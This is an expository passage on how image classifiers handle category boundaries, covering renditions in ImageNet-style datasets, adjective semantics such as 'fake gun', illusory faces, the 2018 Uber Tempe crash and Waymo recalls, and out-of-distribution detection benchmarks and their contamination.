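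All ten models did worse on renditions. The three chat models lost the least accuracy, and Volkov and colleagues suggest that training with language helps a model generalise to stylised pictures. The evidence is fairly weak. With only 410 photographs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so GPT-5.4's loss of nine photographs could be chance, though EfficientNetV2's loss of about 40 is too large for that. SigLIP2 was also trained on text, yet it lost as much accuracy as EVA-02. The renditions may also come from harder categories than the other photographs. The chat models still had the lowest accuracy on renditions, between 73% and 76%, because they were less accurate to begin with.

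### Earlier tests made of drawings and renditions

Researchers had already built separate tests out of renditions. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch to test whether classifiers rely on overall shape or on details such as texture. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of ImageNet's 1,000 category names, and accepted only black-and-white results. They started with 100 images per category, deleted the wrong ones by hand and aimed to keep 50. Where fewer than 50 were left, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet, a 2012 network, classified only 12.0% of the sketches correctly. It classified one sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, probably because of the fur.

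Wang and colleagues assume that, for most categories of interest, an image belongs to a category because of its large-scale structure. On this assumption, a sketch of a tortoise is a perfectly good example of "tortoise". The assumption works less well for substances. One sketch was labelled "red wine", so AlexNet's answer, "goblet", counted as a mistake. Wang and colleagues concede that the picture includes part of a goblet, whereas a black-and-white sketch can hardly show that wine is red. The label depended on the search query, as it did for ImageNet's photographs.

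ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") has 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet categories. Hendrycks and colleagues collected them mainly from Flickr, using queries such as "lighthouse cartoon" and words such as "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Crowd workers selected the images that matched the query, and graduate students checked their selections. The team left out most of ImageNet's categories, partly because annotators would have struggled to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs in the 200 categories and 63.9% of the renditions.

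Hendrycks and colleagues argue that classifiers should be able to identify what a drawing depicts, because people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. This is a good reason to expect that ability, but it does not show that a drawing belongs to the same category as the thing it depicts. A test that accepts only one label cannot distinguish between identifying what a drawing depicts and placing the drawing itself in that category.

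Both tests also seem to contain ordinary label errors. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues looked at images for which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2, gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the label for 13.4% of such images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 4.7% among ImageNet's own photographs with corrected labels. The team attributed the difference to wrong labels and estimated 2,861 errors in ImageNet-Sketch and, by the same calculation, 456 in ImageNet-R. They call these figures lower bounds, assuming that the two models share mistakes no more often on renditions than on photographs. But both models did worse on ReImageNet's renditions, so some of these apparent label errors may be the models' own mistakes.

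### "Stone lion" and "fake gun"

Linguists have studied phrases like "stone lion" and "fake gun" because they complicate the theory of how adjectives combine with nouns. The simplest adjectives narrow a noun down. A carnivorous mammal is both carnivorous and a mammal. "Skilful" is less simple, because a skilful surgeon who also plays the violin may play it badly, but a skilful surgeon is always a surgeon. The traditional theory puts "fake" in a separate group of "privative" adjectives, which rule out the noun they modify. If ‖gun‖ is the set of all guns and ∅ is the empty set, then

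‖fake gun‖ ∩ ‖gun‖ = ∅

so nothing is both a fake gun and a gun.

Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, argues that there are no privative adjectives. People ask "Is that gun real or fake?", and if fake guns were not guns, the words "that gun" would already answer the question. "Real gun" would be an equally odd phrase, since every gun would be real. Partee also cites evidence from Polish, in which speakers can separate some adjectives from their nouns. The rules for doing this look much more orderly if "fake" belongs in the same group as "skilful". She proposes that "fake" and "real" make listeners widen the noun. If gun* is the wider sense, then

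‖gun*‖ = ‖gun‖ ∪ ‖fake gun‖

and "fake" picks out some of the things in this larger set, just as "skilful" picks out some of the surgeons. In earlier work with the philosopher Hans Kamp, Partee had noticed that "stone lion" behaves in a similar way. Nothing can be made of stone and also be a lion in the usual sense, and it seems to be the noun that shifts its meaning to remove the conflict.

*Keeping Fake Simple* (Guerrini, 2024) defends the view that a fake gun is not a gun. It defines a fake gun as something that isn't a gun but that someone meant to resemble one. Guerrini argues that this definition, unlike its rivals, gives the right results when "fake" is repeated. For example, if a smuggler paints a working pistol to look like a plastic toy, the pistol is a fake fake gun, because the smuggler meant it to resemble a fake gun and it is not one.

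What makes something fake can also depend on the situation. Guerrini (2018), in *The Natural Language Interpretation of "Fake"*, imagines a world in which people use guns as keys. There, "that's a fake gun" would mean that it can't open a door, even if it could kill. Similarly, a fake Rolex may be a real watch. A Harvard dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* (2025), says only that a fake gun is "usually" not a gun, and finds that more than one class of adjectives can exclude things from a category in this way. "Stone" can do so too, although a stone bridge is still a bridge.

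A third theory attributes the complication to the noun. Del Pinal, in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, holds that one part of a noun's meaning determines what the noun applies to, another part does not, and phrases like "fake gun" use both. The question is still open, and *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) lists all three theories among the competing accounts.

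Guerrini's definition refers to what the maker intended, which also seems to matter when children name pictures. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologists Paul Bloom and Lori Markson asked three- and four-year-olds to draw several things, including a balloon and a lollipop. These two drawings usually looked much the same, but the children later generally named them according to what they had meant to draw. An annotator who saw only a photograph of the drawing would have to guess what the child meant. A child who calls the drawing a balloon may not think it is one, just as adults point at a photograph and say "that's my sister" without confusing the two.

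### Stretched words or wider categories

An annotator who labels a photograph of a statue "lion" may be stretching the word for the occasion, as Partee's theory suggests, or the category of lions may include statues. The wider category would explain why a tourist can truthfully report seeing four lions in Trafalgar Square, all of them bronze. But it would also make it false that all lions are mammals, and a hotel guest who saw a statue of a lion in the corridor and shouted that there was a lion there would be telling the truth.

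The idea of stretching explains these cases better. People who hear about the lions in Trafalgar Square know that the word must mean statues, whereas people in the hotel have no reason to take it that way. Stretching also explains why "triceratops" is an acceptable label for a plastic toy, since nobody sorting photographs expects to find a living one.

A label in a dataset has no such context, so "lion" looks the same whether the annotator was thinking of an animal or a statue. The rendition mark restores some of this context, much as "stone" does in "stone lion". Anyone using ReImageNet can therefore include the renditions or leave them out, though the mark does not show which theory of the word is right.

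### Faces in clouds and sockets

Toymakers design toy guns to look like guns, but a cloud that looks like a face does so by accident. Seeing a face in a cloud or another object is called face pareidolia. Whether a face seen in an electrical socket counts as a face depends on whether "face" means a part of a body or a pattern that looks like one. More facts would not help people decide, because they already know that nobody is there. A similar question is whether the Mona Lisa's painted smile counts as a smile.

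Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, collected about 5,000 web images of illusory faces, drew boxes around the faces and removed any image containing a real human or animal face. They judged only 47% of the illusory faces to be accidental rather than designed, so the collection also includes things closer to deliberate depictions of faces.

The team then tested two versions of RetinaFace, a program that detects human faces. They scored each by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high only if a detector finds most of the faces and raises few false alarms.

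| Extra training | Smaller version (MobileNet) | Larger version (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |

Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see illusory faces partly because their ancestors needed to notice animals as well as other people. They say that training on animal faces closes about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. This is true of the larger version, but in the smaller one the figure is only 29%. The low scores in the first row are not necessarily a fault. This test treats every illusory face as a face to be detected, so a detector loses marks for ignoring a socket, even though ignoring it would be correct in a test of human faces.

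To explain why people don't see faces in every texture, Hamilton and colleagues offer a simple model. A face has four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each region needs its own kind of feature. Random features of each kind occur at an average rate of λ per region. The probability that a region contains exactly one feature of the right kind is λe^(−λ), and the probability that it contains none of the other three kinds is e^(−3λ). The probability that all four regions are right is therefore

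P = (λe^(−λ) × e^(−3λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

The chance that an image contains a face is highest when λ is 1/4, at about 1 in 14,000. When λ is 1, it falls to about 1 in 9 million, because there are nearly always extra features in the wrong places. A very plain image rarely has enough features to make a face. People shown random noise reported the most faces at a medium level of detail, and so did the retrained detectors.

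In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested models on the same collection of illusory faces. RetinaFace accepted only about 1% of them. Six other models chose a description for each face: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, with "human" defined as "a human face". Annotators had judged that 3,408 of the faces looked like something other than a human, but three of the six models called about half of these "human".

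To see whether the models were responding to the face, the team repeated the question for 400 of these images, using a piece of the background, the face cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the face's average colour. The table shows how often four of the models answered "human".

| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled face | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
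| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL called similar shares of the illusory faces "human", but only LLaVA-1.5 did so because of the face. Qwen2-VL gave the same answer when it received no image. Both are small, older models, so the figures are poor evidence about the best current ones. But the results do show that a label can match what some people see without depending on the picture.

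The wording of the question also affected the results. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11.0% of the 400 illusory faces "human" when the question gave only the category names, and 59.0% when it also gave the definitions. The figure rose to 96.2% when the question mentioned a possible "face-like pattern" and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. Some of this increase is legitimate because the wider category covers more images. But with this wording, LLaVA-1.5 also labelled every patch of plain colour "human", which is wrong under any of the definitions.

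SmolVLM put nearly nine in ten of the illusory faces in "other", which the question defined as "none of the above". That answer was often literally correct, because the question defined "animal" as "an animal face" and the collection contains no real ones. It looks like a failure if the faces should be classified by what they resemble. Like the annotators with the toy gun, SmolVLM had to give one answer for both what the thing looks like and what it is.

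### How the purpose decides

Suppose a camera at the gate of a safari lodge photographs a stone lion. A program that counts wildlife should report no lions, because including the statue would inflate the population estimate. A program that catalogues the lodge's sculptures should report one, and should ignore a live lion lying beside it. The correct output differs between the programs, even though their designers agree about what is in the photograph.

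If the training data label both statues and animals simply as "lion", neither a program that counts wildlife nor one that catalogues statues can learn to tell them apart from the labels. If annotators also mark the statues as renditions, the designer of the wildlife counter can leave them out and the designer of the catalogue can keep only the statues. A stuffed lion is harder to label. The skin came from a real lion, but a taxidermist chose the pose and added glass eyes, so careful annotators could disagree about whether it is a rendition. The disagreement would not matter for the wildlife count, which should leave out dead lions anyway, but a museum with separate catalogues for animal specimens and sculptures would have to decide.

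## A pedestrian pushing a bicycle: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Self-driving software classifies the things around the car largely to predict where they will go. A van parked at the kerb will probably stay there, while a pedestrian standing next to it may step into the road. A wrong classification may lead to a wrong prediction, which the car may act on within a second or two.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

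### The last six seconds

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", for unknown objects. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its category. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow the lane. The software gave an "other" object no goal and predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded before the change.

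The table shows how the software classified Herzberg. The first classification came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
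| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Herzberg was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead when the radar detected her, and she was walking from the car's left to its right. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with her classified as "other", it planned to steer around her on the right. This would have avoided a stationary object, but she was walking in that direction. The plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

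The software did not register an emergency until then. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

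The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The software's mistakes are relevant here because they involve categories, but they only partly explain the crash.

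### An error, a missing goal and a fragile memory

The software's perceptual error was that it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The label "vehicle" was false, and "bicycle" described only part of what was there. "Other" was not exactly false, but it led the software to predict wrongly that the object was stationary, when an unidentified object may still be moving.

It is less clear whether the software had a category for someone like her, because the NTSB describes this in two ways. In one passage, it says the software did not classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, and the design did not allow for jaywalking. But its description of the design implies that the software could classify people as pedestrians anywhere, and only those near a crosswalk were assigned a goal. The software could still predict from the speed of other pedestrians that they would cross,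 if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The second description is more detailed and seems more likely to be right. If so, the software had a category for Herzberg but was not designed to expect people in that category to cross the road there.

The planning software also depended on a stable classification. Any object that had moved from the turning lanes into the left lane was likely to keep moving right. The software had the positions that showed this movement but disregarded them each time the object's classification changed.

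A rough calculation from NTSB's figures shows how much this mattered. When the software predicted that the "bicycle" would follow the left lane, 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 46 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.9 m/s. Uber's limits allowed braking of up to 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, in which the car would have covered 25.6 metres and slowed to 15.0 m/s. The remaining distance to a stop would have been

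15.0² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

which makes about 42 metres in total. The margin is thin, and the calculation ignores delays in the computer and the brakes. But the car did not need to stop completely, because slowing down would have given Herzberg more time to get across. Had the software predicted her path correctly at that moment, it could probably have avoided her while still classifying her as a bicycle.

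### Was she a borderline case?

Anyone who saw Herzberg would have recognised her as a person. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer in similar dark clothing stood with a bicycle near the edge of the turning lane. A colleague driving the same SUV at 5 mph could see the officer when the car was 637 feet (194 metres) from the crash site. That driver knew what to look for, so the test doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to react.

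A photograph of the scene would be a multi-label image because it would contain both a person and a bicycle, much like the ImageNet photographs of a computer mouse on a desk. It may be unclear whether someone pushing a bicycle is a "bicyclist", but a driver doesn't need to decide, because the right response is to brake either way. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, states that the software never correctly predicted her goal "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist", which suggests that either label would have been acceptable. The distinction had serious consequences only because Uber had designed its software to predict that cyclists would follow their lane.

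Uber had foreseen people crossing away from a crosswalk, so this was not the kind of unforeseen case that open texture involves. The company relied on its operators to deal with such pedestrians, and used motorised dummies on a closed course to train them to watch for jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

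### A pickup truck towed backwards

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, encountered a stranger object: a pickup truck being towed backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo taxi came up behind in that next lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

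In its recall filing on the collisions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo said the software had "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024). Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*.

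Neither explanation suggests that the software misclassified the pickup, which was clearly a vehicle. Vehicles usually move in the direction their wheels point, but this one went wherever the tow truck pulled it. Waymo's engineers had apparently not foreseen this way of moving, so a better definition of "vehicle" would not have helped.

Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare" and updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January. Its estimate may be right, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, as the second collision shows. Two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently.

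### Avoiding anything that occupies space

Engineers can instead make the car avoid anything that occupies space, whatever it is. The software divides the road ahead into a grid of small cells and estimates the probability that each one is occupied. Suppose the odds that a cell is occupied start even, and a laser reflection is four times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one. One reflection raises the odds to 4 to 1, and three independent reflections raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%.

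The software can also compare successive grids to estimate how the contents of the cells are moving. Something that has been crossing the road for two seconds will probably keep crossing, whether it is a pedestrian, a deer or a rolling shopping trolley. The estimate doesn't use categories, so the object's past positions are kept even if its category changes. Unlike statistical tests for unfamiliar images, this method doesn't need to determine whether the object is unusual. In Tempe the lidar detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, so a grid would have had plenty of data.

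The trouble is that cars can safely drive through some of the things they detect. Steam from a manhole reflects laser light and may look like an obstacle. A plastic bag really does occupy space, but hitting it is harmless, and braking hard for it could cause the car behind to crash. Let p be the probability that an object is dangerous to hit, H the harm of hitting a dangerous object, and B the expected harm of an unnecessary emergency stop. Braking is the better choice if

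pH > (1 − p)B, which means p > B / (B + H)

If H is 1,000 times B, the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.1%. If the software couldn't identify an object, it could rarely be confident enough that the object was harmless, so the car would stop for nearly every bag. If it could recognise bags, the car could keep the low threshold and still drive normally.

A classifier that relies on cameras may mistake a life-size picture of a person on the side of a van for a pedestrian, whereas the grid correctly shows only the van's flat side. But the grid may not distinguish the van from a real person leaning against it, who could step into the road. The car needs categories to predict what stationary things might do next.

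Some obstacles also take up very little space. Waymo cars hit chains, gates and other barriers 16 times between 2022 and late 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025). The recall filing, quoted in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*, attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, which covers nearly every possible failure. A thin chain across a driveway plausibly returns few laser reflections.

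Empty space can also be unsafe or illegal to enter. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", by failing to recognise the zone, or both. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered lanes under construction near San Francisco and drove between the cones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The gap between two rows of cones has no obstacles in it, so a driver has to know what the cones mean to stay out.

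The same is true of the empty lane beside a school bus that has stopped to pick up children. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. There was no crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that six vehicles passed the bus and the Waymo car had been the first to stop. The bus, like Herzberg, clearly belonged to its category, but this time a person made the classification error.

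### What companies have changed

Uber changed its software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even if this would only reduce the force of the impact. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had previously disabled this system whenever the experimental software controlled the car. Volvo had simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

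In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. This is weak evidence that Uber had fixed the planning fault, because the new software recognised her correctly and the simulation therefore did not test what the software would do if the classification kept changing.

A more recent collision shows the value of braking even when it is too late to stop. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from between stopped vehicles, causing minor injuries. The NTSB confirms that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes Waymo as saying that the car detected the child immediately and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. Uber's March 2018 software would have held back hard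 braking in such an emergency.

Companies can now correct a newly discovered mistake across a fleet within weeks, as Waymo did after the towing collisions, but the correction may not work. Waymo finished updating its cars' response to stopped school buses on 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The Austin car passed a stopped school bus eight weeks later. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

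## Tests for objects outside the known categories

A classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories must assign every photograph to one of them, even when none fits. Shown a fur seal, which is not one of the categories, it will probably answer "sea lion". Researchers therefore add a test to reject photographs that fit none of the categories, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. If the test rejects a photograph, the program can decline to answer, ask a person or switch to some safe behaviour.

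*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as out-of-distribution only if it contains no object from any known category, even in the background.

### A new category or a new style

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two ways an image can differ from the training data. In "semantic shift", the image shows a new category. In "covariate shift", the category is familiar but something else has changed, such as the lighting or style. For an ImageNet classifier, an ordinary photograph of a doughnut is an example of semantic shift, and a cartoon of a lighthouse is an example of covariate shift.

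Researchers agree that a detector should reject objects from unknown categories, but benchmarks differ on how to treat known categories in a new style, such as cartoons. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that earlier tests either left out such images or counted them as out-of-distribution. It argues that detectors should accept them, because a classifier is supposed to generalise beyond its training examples. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) likewise describes ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions, as a test of generalisation.

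Benchmarks add to the trouble because they do not specify which kind of shift they are meant to capture, as *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* points out. Both kinds of detector are useful. If a rejection means that no label on the list is right, the detector should accept the cartoon lighthouse. If it means that the label may be unreliable, the detector can reasonably reject a night-time photograph of a familiar street, since the classifier will probably do worse in the dark. A yes-or-no answer does not show the user which of these a rejection means.

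Existing detectors respond to changes in both content and style. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on images that differed from ImageNet to varying degrees in each. Changes in content had the larger effect, but many methods also became more likely to reject images the team generated in drastic styles such as papercut, apparently because of the style itself.

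### Two scores, and a fox that passes both

A detector gives each image a score S and accepts the image as known if S reaches a threshold. The standard baseline uses the classifier's highest probability. Its name is the maximum softmax probability, after the softmax formula that turns raw scores into probabilities:

S = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The energy score uses the raw scores directly:

S = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

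Unlike the probabilities, this score depends on the overall size of the raw scores. The table shows both scores for the invented classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits, with invented thresholds of 50% and 3.0.

| Photograph | Raw scores (cat, dog, rabbit) | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat or a dog at dusk | 3.0, 2.8, 0.0 | 53.5%, accepted | 3.6, accepted |
| A ferret | 1.0, 0.8, −2.0 | 53.5%, accepted | 1.6, rejected |
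| A fox | 2.0, 8.0, 0.0 | 99.7%, accepted | 8.0, accepted |

The energy score flags the ferret because all three of its raw scores are low, but not the fox, which resembles dogs enough to get a high raw score for "dog". Changing the thresholds won't help, since any threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the real cat or dog at dusk.

The same thing happens with real classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, on 100 photographs of doughnuts. The maximum softmax test accepted 81 of them as known, and the energy test accepted 80. Models usually classified the doughnuts as bagels.

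Other methods use the features that the network computes just before its last layer. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features h lie from the average features μ of the nearest category, and allows for how much the features normally vary (Σ, their covariance matrix):

S = −min over categories c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Relative Mahalanobis takes the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and a class average, then subtracts the distance between those features and the average of all the training images. ViM adds a raw score that grows as an image's features depart from the training images' in directions where the training images hardly vary.

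### How researchers score a detector

The most common measure is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, where "positive" means "accepted as known". Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the known images, then report the share of images from outside the known categories that it also accepts. A lower share is better. Accepting 95% of the known images can require a lax threshold. For two ImageNet classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared, it was a maximum softmax probability of only 38%, because the classifiers were unsure about many of the known photographs.

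The other usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outsider, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S_known > S_outsider) + ½ P(S_known = S_outsider)

Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Neither measure accounts for how rare outsiders are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs are outsiders and that the false-positive rate is 17%, which is good by current standards. The detector rejects 83 of the outsiders but also 495 (5%) of the 9,900 known photographs, so only about one in seven rejected photographs is an outsider.

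### Known objects in the "unknown" test sets

Both measures are accurate only if the test outsiders don't belong to any known category. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of eleven test sets used with ImageNet. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. Among the rest, the share that contained an ImageNet category ranged from 2.5%, in a set of plant photographs from the website iNaturalist, to 59.5%. In three sets it was more than half. The table shows seven of the eleven sets.

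| Test set | Images with a known category | Example of the overlap (ImageNet category) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | Hayfields ("hay") |
| Species | 57.0% | Fungi ("mushroom") |
| COOD | 38.2% | Orange trees ("orange") |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | Bobwhite quails ("quail") |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% | Organ pipes ("organ") |
| Textures | 25.6% | Striped things ("zebra") |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | Pickles ("cucumber") |

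Some of these overlaps come from the categories themselves. A bobwhite quail is always a quail, so every correctly labelled picture of one is a mistake in the test set. Others depend on what a particular photograph happens to show. "Sky" is not an ImageNet category, but a picture of the sky may have an aeroplane in it, and a picture of a table knife often includes a plate. Several of the test sets draw on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 categories come from, and their makers assumed that any category outside the 1,000 was new.

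The contamination penalises good classifiers. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. The vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the maximum softmax test accepted the photograph and the benchmark recorded an error. The older ResNet-50 gave the wrong answer "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the test rejected the photograph and the benchmark recorded a success.

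Even a perfect detector would score badly on a test set that includes known objects. Such objects appear in 59.5% of the Places images, so a detector that accepted 95% of the images with known objects and none of the others would still have a false-positive rate of about 57%. On Species, Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in more than 85% of the images counted as false positives for one strong detector.

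### How NINCO changed the ranking

The team then built a cleaner test set called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 categories, over half of them species of animals, plants and other organisms. The researchers inspected every image themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. The screen showed a classifier's five best guesses to remind them of the 1,000 known categories. They removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible, and any image they could not decide on.

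The team also had to decide whether whole categories could serve as outsiders. ImageNet's orangutan category lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, a name that covers only the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the first name but not the second, so the team excluded it from the outsiders, since it would be unfair to count it as an error when a detector accepts one. They allowed the northern elephant seal on biological grounds, because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion.

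The table gives average false-positive rates over the 64 categories for three classifiers. The first two had extra training on ImageNet-21K.

| Method | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 51.9% | 47.2% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 43.3% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 49.6% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 42.4% | 69.5% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 41.5% | 78.6% |

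ViM was the best method for the vision transformer on the older test sets, but on NINCO Mahalanobis was best and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second. Among classifiers using the maximum softmax score, vision transformers pretrained on captioned images did best on the older sets, but ConvNeXt beat them on NINCO.

These changes may also reflect NINCO's different and often harder categories, not just the cleaning. But when the team removed the known objects from samples of four of the older sets, the Mahalanobis method improved more than the maximum softmax on all four, so contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis method's advantage. Any single ranking may be unreliable, since the table shows that the best method for the vision transformer was the worst of the five for ResNet-50.

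### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test set drawn from ImageNet's mistakes. The work started with 2,597 validation photographs that the ReImageNet annotators had not assigned to any category, usually because they were uncertain. Two trained annotators examined each photograph using a chat model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ImageNet categories. A third joined them when they disagreed.

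A known category appeared in 962 of the photographs, 980 remained unclear, and the other 655 became the test set. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the photographs as definitely outside ImageNet's categories, but 197 of these contained a known category, so even people who know the list well can evidently overlook a name on it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detection methods on eight classifiers. Variants of the Mahalanobis method did best on six of the classifiers, mainly because of a 2025 refinement called Mahalanobis++, which first scales all feature vectors to the same length. The table shows the results for EVA-02, the most accurate of the eight.

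| Outsiders | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| Cleaned samples of the eleven older sets | 12.2% | 97.4% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD (not cleaned) | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

These figures are somewhat flattering, because each comes from whichever of the 21 methods did best on that set. The order of difficulty in the last two rows also depends on the measure. Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest set by false-positive rate, but ImageNet-1K-OOD is slightly harder by AUROC.

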